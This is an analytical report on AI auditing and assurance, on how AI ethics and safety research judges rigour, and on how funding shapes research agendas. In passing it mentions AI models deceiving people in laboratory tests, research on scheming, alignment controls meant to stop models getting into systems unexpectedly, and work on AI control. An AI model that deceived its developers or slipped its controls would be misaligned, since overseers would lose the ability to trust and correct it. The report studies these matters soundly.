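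Buyers have little way of telling good assurance from bad. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves result in harm. Certificates for practitioners exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. The government considered three remedies:

| Option | What a buyer would learn | Main difficulties |
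|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | This auditor has the right skills | Few suitable courses; unclear where the profession begins and ends |
| Certify processes | This method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | Slow and costly; best practice is still changing |
| Accredit firms | This firm is competent and impartial | Few standards to check against; firms offer very different services |

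It chose people first because it thought the market too immature for the other two. It warned that certifying processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist" and would make it harder for a firm to change its methods as knowledge improved.

The same warning applies less strongly to certifying people. An auditing exam also needs agreed answers, which somebody has to choose, but auditors can keep learning better methods after they are certified. A certified method stays the same until someone certifies a new one. The government was also cautious about certifying people, and said it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body.

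Certification could even lengthen the list of problems. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. If an exam tested this seriously, more auditors would study those effects than would by choice.

In June 2026 the government convened a consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. It is working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from the companies they assess. The eight founding members are BCS, the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, a professional institute for quality managers, two individual experts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. None is a trade union, a consumer group or a disability organisation. techUK leads a separate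 industry group, whose job is to keep the work "grounded in how industry operates today". The trust and safety glossary took a similar approach, and it could not include harms that no company worked on.

The National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards in Britain, leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. As techUK's *One year on* (2026) points out, buyers can't easily compare the claims of different assurance firms without common benchmarks and metrics. The laboratory's chief executive wants consistent tests of claims about "AI safety, robustness, and performance". Tests for effects on society may take longer to develop. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found these effects hard to measure, and found limited evidence that current assurance methods work.

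### What people in the business think

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who audit or test AI systems, set standards or train auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance team needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about what the team should then do. Some used "audit" for almost any check, while others, especially those with experience in finance, thought the word had a precise meaning and should not be used for anything else.

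Many of them disliked the standards they had to work with. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, often requires only that a company have a certain process. One auditor said that a company could comply by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount. Several also criticised New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a bias audit that compares the rates at which different groups pass. As with the four-fifths rule in the Pymetrics audit, software can do well on this measure and still be bad at choosing workers.

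The interviewees disagreed about whether a poor standard is better than none. Some thought New York's law had at least made audits normal, and that better audits could follow. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise and discredit the people who do it. Edelman's research on workplace complaint procedures gives more support to the second view, but employers had decades to shape how courts read the Civil Rights Act, and New York's law is only a few years old.

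Nearly all of them favoured some kind of certificate or accreditation, but many thought their own organisation should provide it. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is not a "silver bullet".

Employers also haven't agreed on the job that certificates should qualify people for. techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession, A Field in Formation* (2025) found that responsible AI practitioners in Britain lacked clear roles, career paths and standard training. Clear roles matter a good deal in auditing. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees stressed the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying out the audit, because someone who does both ends up judging their own work.

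### How much would an auditor see?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable ("frontier") models, keep most of the relevant information to themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving outside auditors secure access to it. They also set out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Several members of this large group work for organisations that test AI systems, so they too would benefit from more demand for audits.

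| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about that system | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
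| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; any decision the auditor wants to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable, and that levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if investment began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

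Better access doesn't by itself determine which harms an auditor looks for. The proposal covers four categories of risk that people can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. These are deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud; systems that behave in ways nobody intended; theft of models or data, and other information security failures; and harms that emerge as people use AI, such as addiction, emotional dependence and self-harm.

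Brundage and colleagues found that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI left out the last category, and that company policies and the EU's code of practice covered it only in part. The would-be auditors have therefore added problems to the official list by including this category.

They leave out what they call structural risks, which arise as AI changes the society around it. Their examples include people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis, the transformation of the economy, and a society so dependent on AI that a power cut does far more damage. They say they don't oppose auditing such risks, and that requiring companies to disclose more information might help others deal with them.

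To check that the four categories were broad enough, they compared them with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of things that have gone wrong with AI. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. But this check was unlikely to find structural risks, because the database records events that happen on a particular day to particular people, and a profession's gradual loss of a skill may never produce such an event.

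The proposal also leaves out companies that only use AI systems built by others. An employer that used a frontier model to help reject applicants would therefore need a separate audit. Brundage and colleagues expect industry-specific checks to cover such cases, which is a sensible division of work if somebody pays for those checks.

Auditors can also miss risks that are within their remit. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". For example, an auditor might approve a company's best-known chatbot and never learn of an internal model with fewer safeguards. The researchers want auditors to examine the company as a whole, choose their own measures, and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected, none of which a fixed checklist would allow.

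### Auditors by the end of the year

Six companies have promised to appoint auditors well before Britain's consortium is likely to certify any. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they promised that by the end of the month each would have its own safety team and an outside auditor to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

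"Model safety" could mean almost anything. The White House was more specific about the internal controls, which should monitor whether models are aligned in "critical areas" and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. If the auditors follow this, they will concentrate on loss of control and security. Audits would then cover discrimination and emotional dependence only if a company or its auditor chose to add them.

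The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The accord also sets no penalty for missing the deadlines, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The companies will presumably choose and pay these auditors. Groves and colleagues would call that second-party assurance, and they reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, but they point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They wanted progress towards another way of paying auditors by the end of 2026, when the six companies are due to have hired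 theirs.

### Which harms fit an audit?

An audit is easiest to arrange when somebody is responsible for the harm, an auditor can measure it, and a client will pay for the findings. Some harms meet these conditions much better than others.

| Harm | Who is responsible? | Can an auditor measure it? | Who might pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone to attack a computer network | The developer | Yes, by testing the model | The developer, to reassure customers, insurers or officials |
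| A thief copies a model | The developer | Partly, by trying to break in | The developer |
| Hiring software passes fewer women than men | The vendor or employer | Yes, by comparing pass rates | The vendor or employer, where a law requires it |
| Users become dependent on a chatbot | The developer, in part | Only by following users for months | The developer, under pressure |
| A profession loses its skills | Nobody in particular | Not by inspecting one company | Nobody yet |

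Buyers of AI could add to the demand. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes how their purchasing teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. But a bank that buys a chatbot will mainly want to know whether it leaks data or gives customers wrong answers, because those failures would cost the bank money. It has much less reason to pay for a study of how chatbots affect people's friendships.

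The loss of skills is the most worrying row, because Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on it at leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. If researchers publish nothing on a harm, auditors have no test for it, so clients can't ask for an audit. Auditors can't have caused the shortage of research, since frontier AI auditing barely existed in those years.

Auditors have a good reply to much of this criticism. A financial auditor checks a tobacco company's accounts without asking whether it should sell cigarettes, and the check makes the accounts more reliable. An audit that tried to cover the future of the economy would probably be too vague for anyone to fail. On this view, the realistic alternative to a narrow audit is a company that checks its own work. British and American government institutes have also tested AI models before release and found safety problems that the developers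 then fixed.

This is a convincing defence of audits, provided people don't mistake an audited company for a harmless one. Financial auditors have long struggled with this because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which risks the auditor left out, and why. The six companies agreed deadlines in December, but none for publishing such a report.

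## Who decides which methods count as rigorous?

An auditor's findings have little influence unless other experts accept the tests as rigorous, and experts can mean several things by "rigorous". Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. A researcher sends the chatbot 1,000 messages from imaginary lonely users and counts the replies that encourage the user to see friends.

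The result is reproducible if someone else runs the same test and gets the same count. It is valid if the count measures what the researcher says it measures. The researcher might count a reply such as "you could call someone, but I'm always here" as encouragement to call someone, even if it has the opposite effect. The result is relevant if it answers the question that matters, which is whether lonely people become lonelier. To find that out, someone would have to follow real users for months.

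A reviewer can check reproducibility by running the code again. Judging validity takes knowledge of the subject being studied, such as loneliness, as well as of software, and reviewers may disagree about relevance because it depends on what they think matters. So a busy conference or hiring committee will find reproducibility the easiest to reward, even if its members care just as much about validity and relevance.

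*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers mostly take rigour to mean the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods. By that definition, work looks rigorous if it uses a large benchmark, compares many rival systems, and quantifies what others would describe in words. The paper's clearest example of what this definition misses is software meant to detect criminality from a photograph of a face. A researcher can apply the statistics flawlessly and still rely on the discredited idea that a face reveals character. Olteanu and colleagues want rigour to include the choice of problem and the clarity of its terms. Several of them work on responsible AI, so the broader definition would also raise the standing of their own field.

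### What 445 benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. For the Oxford-led review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts then read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
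|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About 97 benchmarks came with no definition of what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because they measured qualities such as "harmlessness". A contested definition is better than none, since readers can see what they are disagreeing with.

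Many researchers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

The 16% figure suggests that the field did not reliably reward even reproducibility. Without a statistical test, readers can't tell whether a model's narrow lead would hold in a second run. The review's own percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

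### Numbers and interviews in AI ethics

The numerical measures of fairness that early AI ethics researchers favoured had practical advantages over interviews and studies of communities. A company can build a numerical measure into its software, a court can compare it with a legal threshold, and a reviewer can recalculate it.

In an invented example, a welfare office uses software to pick claims for fraud checks. One researcher finds that it wrongly flags the same share of every ethnic group. Another interviews 20 claimants and learns that several gave up valid claims because they couldn't understand the letter or reach a person. The statistic is reproducible and validly measures one kind of equality. Each researcher could still fairly accuse the other of lacking rigour, because the statistic misses the harm the claimants describe and the interviews can't show how common that harm is.

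Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value research on human subjects less than others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. But many technical interviewees also criticised reducing a complicated harm to one score, and one interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Low standing only partly explains why research on human subjects is rare, since respondents said the biggest obstacles were a lack of time, money and participants. The people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in this kind of research than most, so the study may understate resistance to it.

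Bo and colleagues cite a case where leaving people out of the research misled a field. Researchers built tools to explain AI systems' decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with the systems. The tools may have done well on their designers' own measures, but when others tested the assumption on people, they found that explanations could lead people to trust the AI too much and make worse decisions.

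Some researchers who prefer other methods have looked for colleagues elsewhere. *Abstracted Away* (2026) is a first-person account by three researchers who felt alienated from computational AI research and were happier among critical scholars of technology based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. Their account can't show how common this experience is. Quantitative methods have also not fully displaced the alternatives. Bo and colleagues note that interviews and work with affected communities are more established in AI ethics than in AI safety.

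### From philosophical argument to experiments

The first writers on AI safety relied mostly on philosophical argument. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Its standing rose as more people took advanced AI seriously, and probably also because safety researchers began running machine-learning experiments, which computer scientists could check.

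An experiment can prove its author wrong, which a philosophical argument seldom does. But researchers can only experiment on the models they have, and the original worry was about later ones. A model that deceives people in a laboratory test shows that such deception is possible. Researchers still have to rely partly on argument to judge whether a far more capable model would deceive its developers.

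Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes another way ordinary standards fit safety research badly. Most AI researchers report average performance, whereas safety researchers often need to show that something terrible won't happen. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, they should worry about the other 0.1%. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Only one person read the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

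AI safety researchers have also changed where they publish. Many post their work on preprint servers, which carry papers before peer review, or on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers who expect AI to surpass people within two years don't want to wait that long. Forum readers often reply quickly and in detail, while peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews.

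The drawback is that fewer sceptics read the work before others build on it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing their methods. Critics of research on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, compare it with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers' hopes influenced what they saw.

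At AI companies, non-researchers may decide what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are accurate, papers with unwelcome conclusions needed more evidence.

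### Judgement in trust and safety

Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety professionals, most of whom had been managers or directors. They argue that these people's expertise depends on emotional and relational skills, such as noticing their own biases and working with other teams.

One interviewee recalled material about a woman driving in Saudi Arabia. Someone who supported women's rights might want to leave it up, but the woman could be killed because of it, so the interviewee thought staff should find a way to remove it when she asked the company to. A metric that compared decisions with the written rules might record the removal as an error. It is plausible that metrics rarely capture such skills, but this is an inference, because Shulruff and Menking did not study metrics. Another interviewee expected the field to become more formal and professional,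 and to lose some flexibility as a result.

Shulruff and Menking asked people about their own work and did not test whether staff with more empathy make better decisions. They also cite an earlier study, based partly on 64 interviews, which concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. A user whose post is removed can also appeal to a written rule more easily than to a stranger's good judgement.

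University researchers can't easily study these decisions, because they don't see what moderators remove. Knittel and Menking (2024), in *Bridging Theory & Practice*, reviewed 75 peer-reviewed works on online harassment and bullying. None analysed posts that a platform had taken down. Several counted abusive words in public posts, a method anyone with the same data could repeat. But if moderators had already removed the worst abuse, the count would measure the abuse they had missed or allowed, not how much people had posted.

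### How far do safety researchers agree?

If reproducibility were all that mattered, experts should easily agree on which research is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far AI safety researchers agree, as part of a study of whether AI models can judge research proposals.

1. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four people scored each proposal.
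3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They allowed no proposal to appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher felt strongly confident, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

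Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77% for the final 92 pairs. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from another researcher who had not discussed the proposals with the confident researcher, then checked whether the same proposal in the pair came out ahead. Agreement is 83% when the same other person scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from pairs chosen because one proposal looked clearly better, so they overstate how often safety researchers agree in general.

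In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which is understandable because the schedule allowed about six minutes for each one before the discussion. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading would not settle those. The ten researchers all came from one AI safety fellowship or one research centre, so an AI ethicist and an alignment researcher would probably agree less than they did.

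AI safety programmes use tests of research judgement to select people. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of some 600 applicants at one stage of its 2026 selection took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures the judgement of AI models by how closely their proposals match what researchers in the same area published the following year, rather than by which proposals experts prefer. This is easy to reproduce, but it treats a field's existing agenda as the right answer, so a good proposal about a neglected harm would score badly. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them rated the ideas that no human paper shared as the weakest. This gives the method some support, because it suggests that most of those ideas were bad rather than missed opportunities, but the experts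 may have shared the field's assumptions.

### Research at $4 an hour

AI systems can now do much of the research on problems that already have a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents read earlier research, proposed a way of retraining the model, tried it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

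Chen and colleagues took validity seriously. They measured each problem with three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each one:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap, so c = 0.5. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these values:

S = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

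If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests. For all ten problems, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven of these problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, excluding training hardware, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

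The agents mostly followed the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods retrained the model on its own better answers. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks, and they point out that without one the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". An agent can reduce social bias defined as letting a person's ethnic group or sex influence what the model writes, but it has no score to improve if the complaint is that hiring software gives employers too much power.

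Cheap automated research could therefore pull effort towards problems that already have benchmarks. This is an inference from the costs, and nobody has yet shown that it is happening. For $1,500, a funder could buy 10 hours of a researcher's time or 375 hours of an agent's. If the funder counts successful results, problems with benchmarks will look like much better value. Quick methods can then take over a field even if nobody in it changes their mind.

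The opposite could also happen, because if agents handle the problems that have scores, human researchers will have more time for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also propose tools that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. Those tools would give more problems scores, but mainly problems that show up in a record of what a model did, and a gradual loss of skills may not show up there. The outcome probably depends on whether employers and funders will pay for work that takes much longer to show results.

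### The case for measurement

Researchers adopted shared scores partly because they had been fooling themselves without them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the practice to an influential complaint that a field was "being deceived by the glamour" of theory instead of looking at performance. In the late 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA had researchers work on concrete problems and scored the results in a common way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that DARPA had the authority and money to make this the norm. So a funder decided what would count as rigorous, and researchers in speech recognition and machine translation soon adopted the approach.

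Benchmark scores can also protect unpopular ideas. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many people looked down on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, until it did strikingly well on a benchmark they understood. Without that result, senior researchers might have kept dismissing it as a fad.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that several alternatives to deep learning faded after about 2014 partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably as models grow. But given deep learning's later success, the more likely explanation for most of the change is that it was simply better.

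*Position* (2026) argues that reviewers should judge machine-learning papers by their ideas and by experiments designed to test them, rather than by small gains on a benchmark. This would help research that no existing benchmark suits. But someone would still have to decide which ideas are good, and the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on that barely more often than chance. A field that relied on such judgements alone would have trouble telling progress from fashion, and well-connected people would probably win most of the arguments.

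Cardiologists misjudged the heart drugs of the 1980s by measuring irregular heartbeats, and they discovered the mistake by measuring deaths. Arguments about the theory had not been enough to reveal it. Similarly, Bean and colleagues want to improve benchmarks rather than abandon them, with clear definitions and evidence that they measure the right thing. Better measures often cost more, as the trial that counted deaths did. If an auditor certifies a cheap measure before anyone has paid for a good one, companies may go on using the cheap one for years.

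## Do money and jobs cause the choice of problems, or follow it?

Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risk from AI, and the researchers it paid were worried about catastrophe. The money may have drawn them to a problem they would otherwise have ignored, or the donors may have already believed in the problem and looked for people who agreed with them.

People also choose jobs that match concerns they already have. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) write in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* that trust and safety teams often attract people who want to protect others, and that veterans and members of the military intelligence community have a major presence on them. If such a team spends much of its time on terrorist propaganda, the budget may be the reason, or the staff may have cared about terrorism before they joined. Sometimes an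 outside event draws money and researchers to a problem at the same time, as when a chatbot suddenly gains millions of users.

To test whether money or jobs cause researchers to choose a problem, we need a case where support changes for a reason unrelated to the problem. Suppose a donor who pays for research on chatbots and loneliness loses a fortune in a property crash. The loss doesn't make loneliness less of a problem or the question harder to study. If the researchers then move to other topics, the money was probably keeping them there. If the donor had instead stopped because a large trial found that chatbots do no harm, we couldn't tell whether the researchers left because of the money or the finding. The test also needs a comparison group, because researchers often change topics anyway.

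### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for subjects the agency has chosen. The economist Kyle Myers used these requests to study how far scientists will change direction for money. His data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. He measured how close a scientist's earlier work was to a request by how much of the request's terminology appeared in the abstracts of the scientist's papers.

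Scientists mostly applied for funding when the request resembled their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to the request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity. Budget size mattered much less.

According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure but also concludes that even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money.

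Funders can still steer science. In an earlier dissertation, *Three Essays On The Costs Of Inducing Innovation*, Myers (2017) found that the NIH can get more research in particular areas by directing money to them. The two findings are consistent if a request mainly attracts scientists who are already close to the subject and lets them do more of it. The drug companies Holman and Bruner discuss had the same kind of influence, because they changed which cardiologists flourished without changing what any of them believed.

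The requests are an imperfect test because, as Myers recognises in an appendix, the agency's choice of topics may itself reflect lobbying, the burden of a disease or a new scientific opportunity. If a subject has just become promising, scientists would want to work on it anyway, and the test would overstate the effect of money. That bias can't easily explain why Myers found the effect to be small.

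Funders can probably get researchers to change topic for less money in AI than in biology. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and laboratory animals, while a machine learning researcher can often keep the same computers and code. It should cost even less to attract people who don't have a topic yet, and AI safety fellowships recruit many people at that stage. A donor who pays for fellowships may therefore get far more influence over the field's questions per dollar than one who tries to get established professors to change topic.

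### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin used the deaths of eminent life scientists to see whether the people at the top of a subfield affect what others do in it. Deaths suit this test because they are about as unrelated to the research problem as any change can be.

1. They listed 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the American academic life science workforce, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61.
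2. For each dead scientist, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find papers similar in content to the scientist's own recent work. Each group of similar papers counted as a subfield.
3. They matched these subfields with comparable ones whose stars were still alive.
4. They compared how the two groups changed after the death.

Relative to the matched subfields, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by other researchers rose by 8.6%. For example, if other researchers' output in the matched subfields went from 100 papers a year to 110, it would have gone from 100 to about 119 in the subfields that had lost a star. The effects grew over time, and after five years the increase from other researchers had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

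Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They took up its mainstream topics but drew on newer research, seldom built on the star's papers, and were unusually likely to write a heavily cited paper. About half of the stars died after a long illness, which would have given them time to prepare a successor, so Azoulay and colleagues analysed sudden deaths separately and found that the main results held in both groups.

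The diseases that these subfields study hadn't changed, so something other than importance and tractability had been keeping ideas out. This is strong evidence that a field's social structure affects its questions, but weaker evidence about money. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers, and the stars don't seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders apparently didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's subfield. Azoulay and colleagues did find fewer newcomers where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, but they call some of their evidence on such gatekeeping only suggestive. They also warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently.

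### Six sudden changes in support

AI ethics, trust and safety, and AI safety are too young for a study on that scale, but support for all three has changed suddenly. In the table, "strong" means that support changed for reasons unrelated to the problems, and that the change clearly altered which problems people worked on.

| Change | Why it happened | Did the problem change too? | Evidence that support was the cause |
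|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of FTX, 2022 | Fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange | Yes, ChatGPT came out the same month | Weak |
| Layoffs at technology companies, 2022–23 | Cost-cutting, a new owner at Twitter, politics | No sign that abuse declined | Weak |
| Winding down of the Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024 | Expiring grants, lawsuits, political pressure | No | Strong, but for one centre |
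| Cancelled US misinformation grants, 2025 | A new government's priorities | No | None yet |
| New name and remit for the UK AI Safety Institute, 2025 | A government decision | Yes, models got better at hacking | Weak |
| US visa limits on content moderation staff, 2025 | A government decision | No | None yet |

### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable Future Fund collapsed with it. In about six months, the fund had made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety, and one estimate that includes other grants puts the total closer to $32 million. Some recipients had to give money back.

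The fraud at FTX has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so the loss of its Future Fund grants should be an excellent test of whether money determines which problems people work on. Some planned work clearly stopped. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on career transitions for people who had lost Future Fund grants. It also invited others who had lost grants to apply for funding, but judged them by its usual standard and did not promise to replace what they had lost.

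Open Philanthropy also had less money than the year before, because share prices had fallen. It briefly paused most new grants in this area, then ranked its own past grants and those of the FTX funders into tiers and set a higher bar for funding. Its opinion therefore became more important for many projects that had lost their FTX funding. That could have narrowed the field even if total funding had soon recovered.

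The field still grew, from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). But ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and brought the subject to the attention of governments, companies and students, so the totals don't show how the field would have fared without ChatGPT.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, is a more informative case. It received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, then $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. By 2023 it had worked out a new agenda on AI control, or limiting the damage from a misaligned model. Grants from the two donors fell by more than two-thirds as this agenda took shape, which counts against the idea that new topics follow new money. But Redwood may have been spending savings from better-funded years, so the case doesn't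 show that it could have done without donors.

The Future Fund's collapse still allows a much better test. By then, the fund had paid some people and only promised money to others. If the two groups had similar plans, comparing what they worked on over the next three years would show how much the money affected their choice of problems.

### When companies cut their safety teams

Many technology companies expanded their safety teams after the 2016 US election, as Duffy (2023) recalls in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, and began to cut them in late 2022. Other departments also lost staff. Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023) cites a count of nearly 160,000 technology jobs lost in 2022 and another 101,000 by the time it was published. A company that is cutting staff everywhere may lay off moderators even if it still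 considers abuse as serious a problem as before.

In this case, though, some executives may have cut teams because they disliked what the teams worked on. Citron and Waldman doubt that economics alone explains the decline, and Jackson finds it hard to believe that companies spending so much on AI were short of money. Tech Policy Press recounts a phone call in 2020 in which Mark Zuckerberg told Donald Trump "I have a staff problem", because Facebook employees wanted the company to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, let many of those employees go. If so, the choice of problem came before the change in jobs.

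Some work stopped altogether. Between November 2022 and November 2023, Meta, X and YouTube dropped 17 safety policies between them, according to a count by the campaign group Free Press cited in the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. In AI ethics, Twitter dismissed most of the team that studied its algorithms for bias. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, but kept the office that writes its rules on responsible AI.

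Other work continued, including child safety work that new laws required. Staff at the 2025 trust and safety conference told Platformer that their jobs had mostly not changed, even at companies that had reversed well-known policies.

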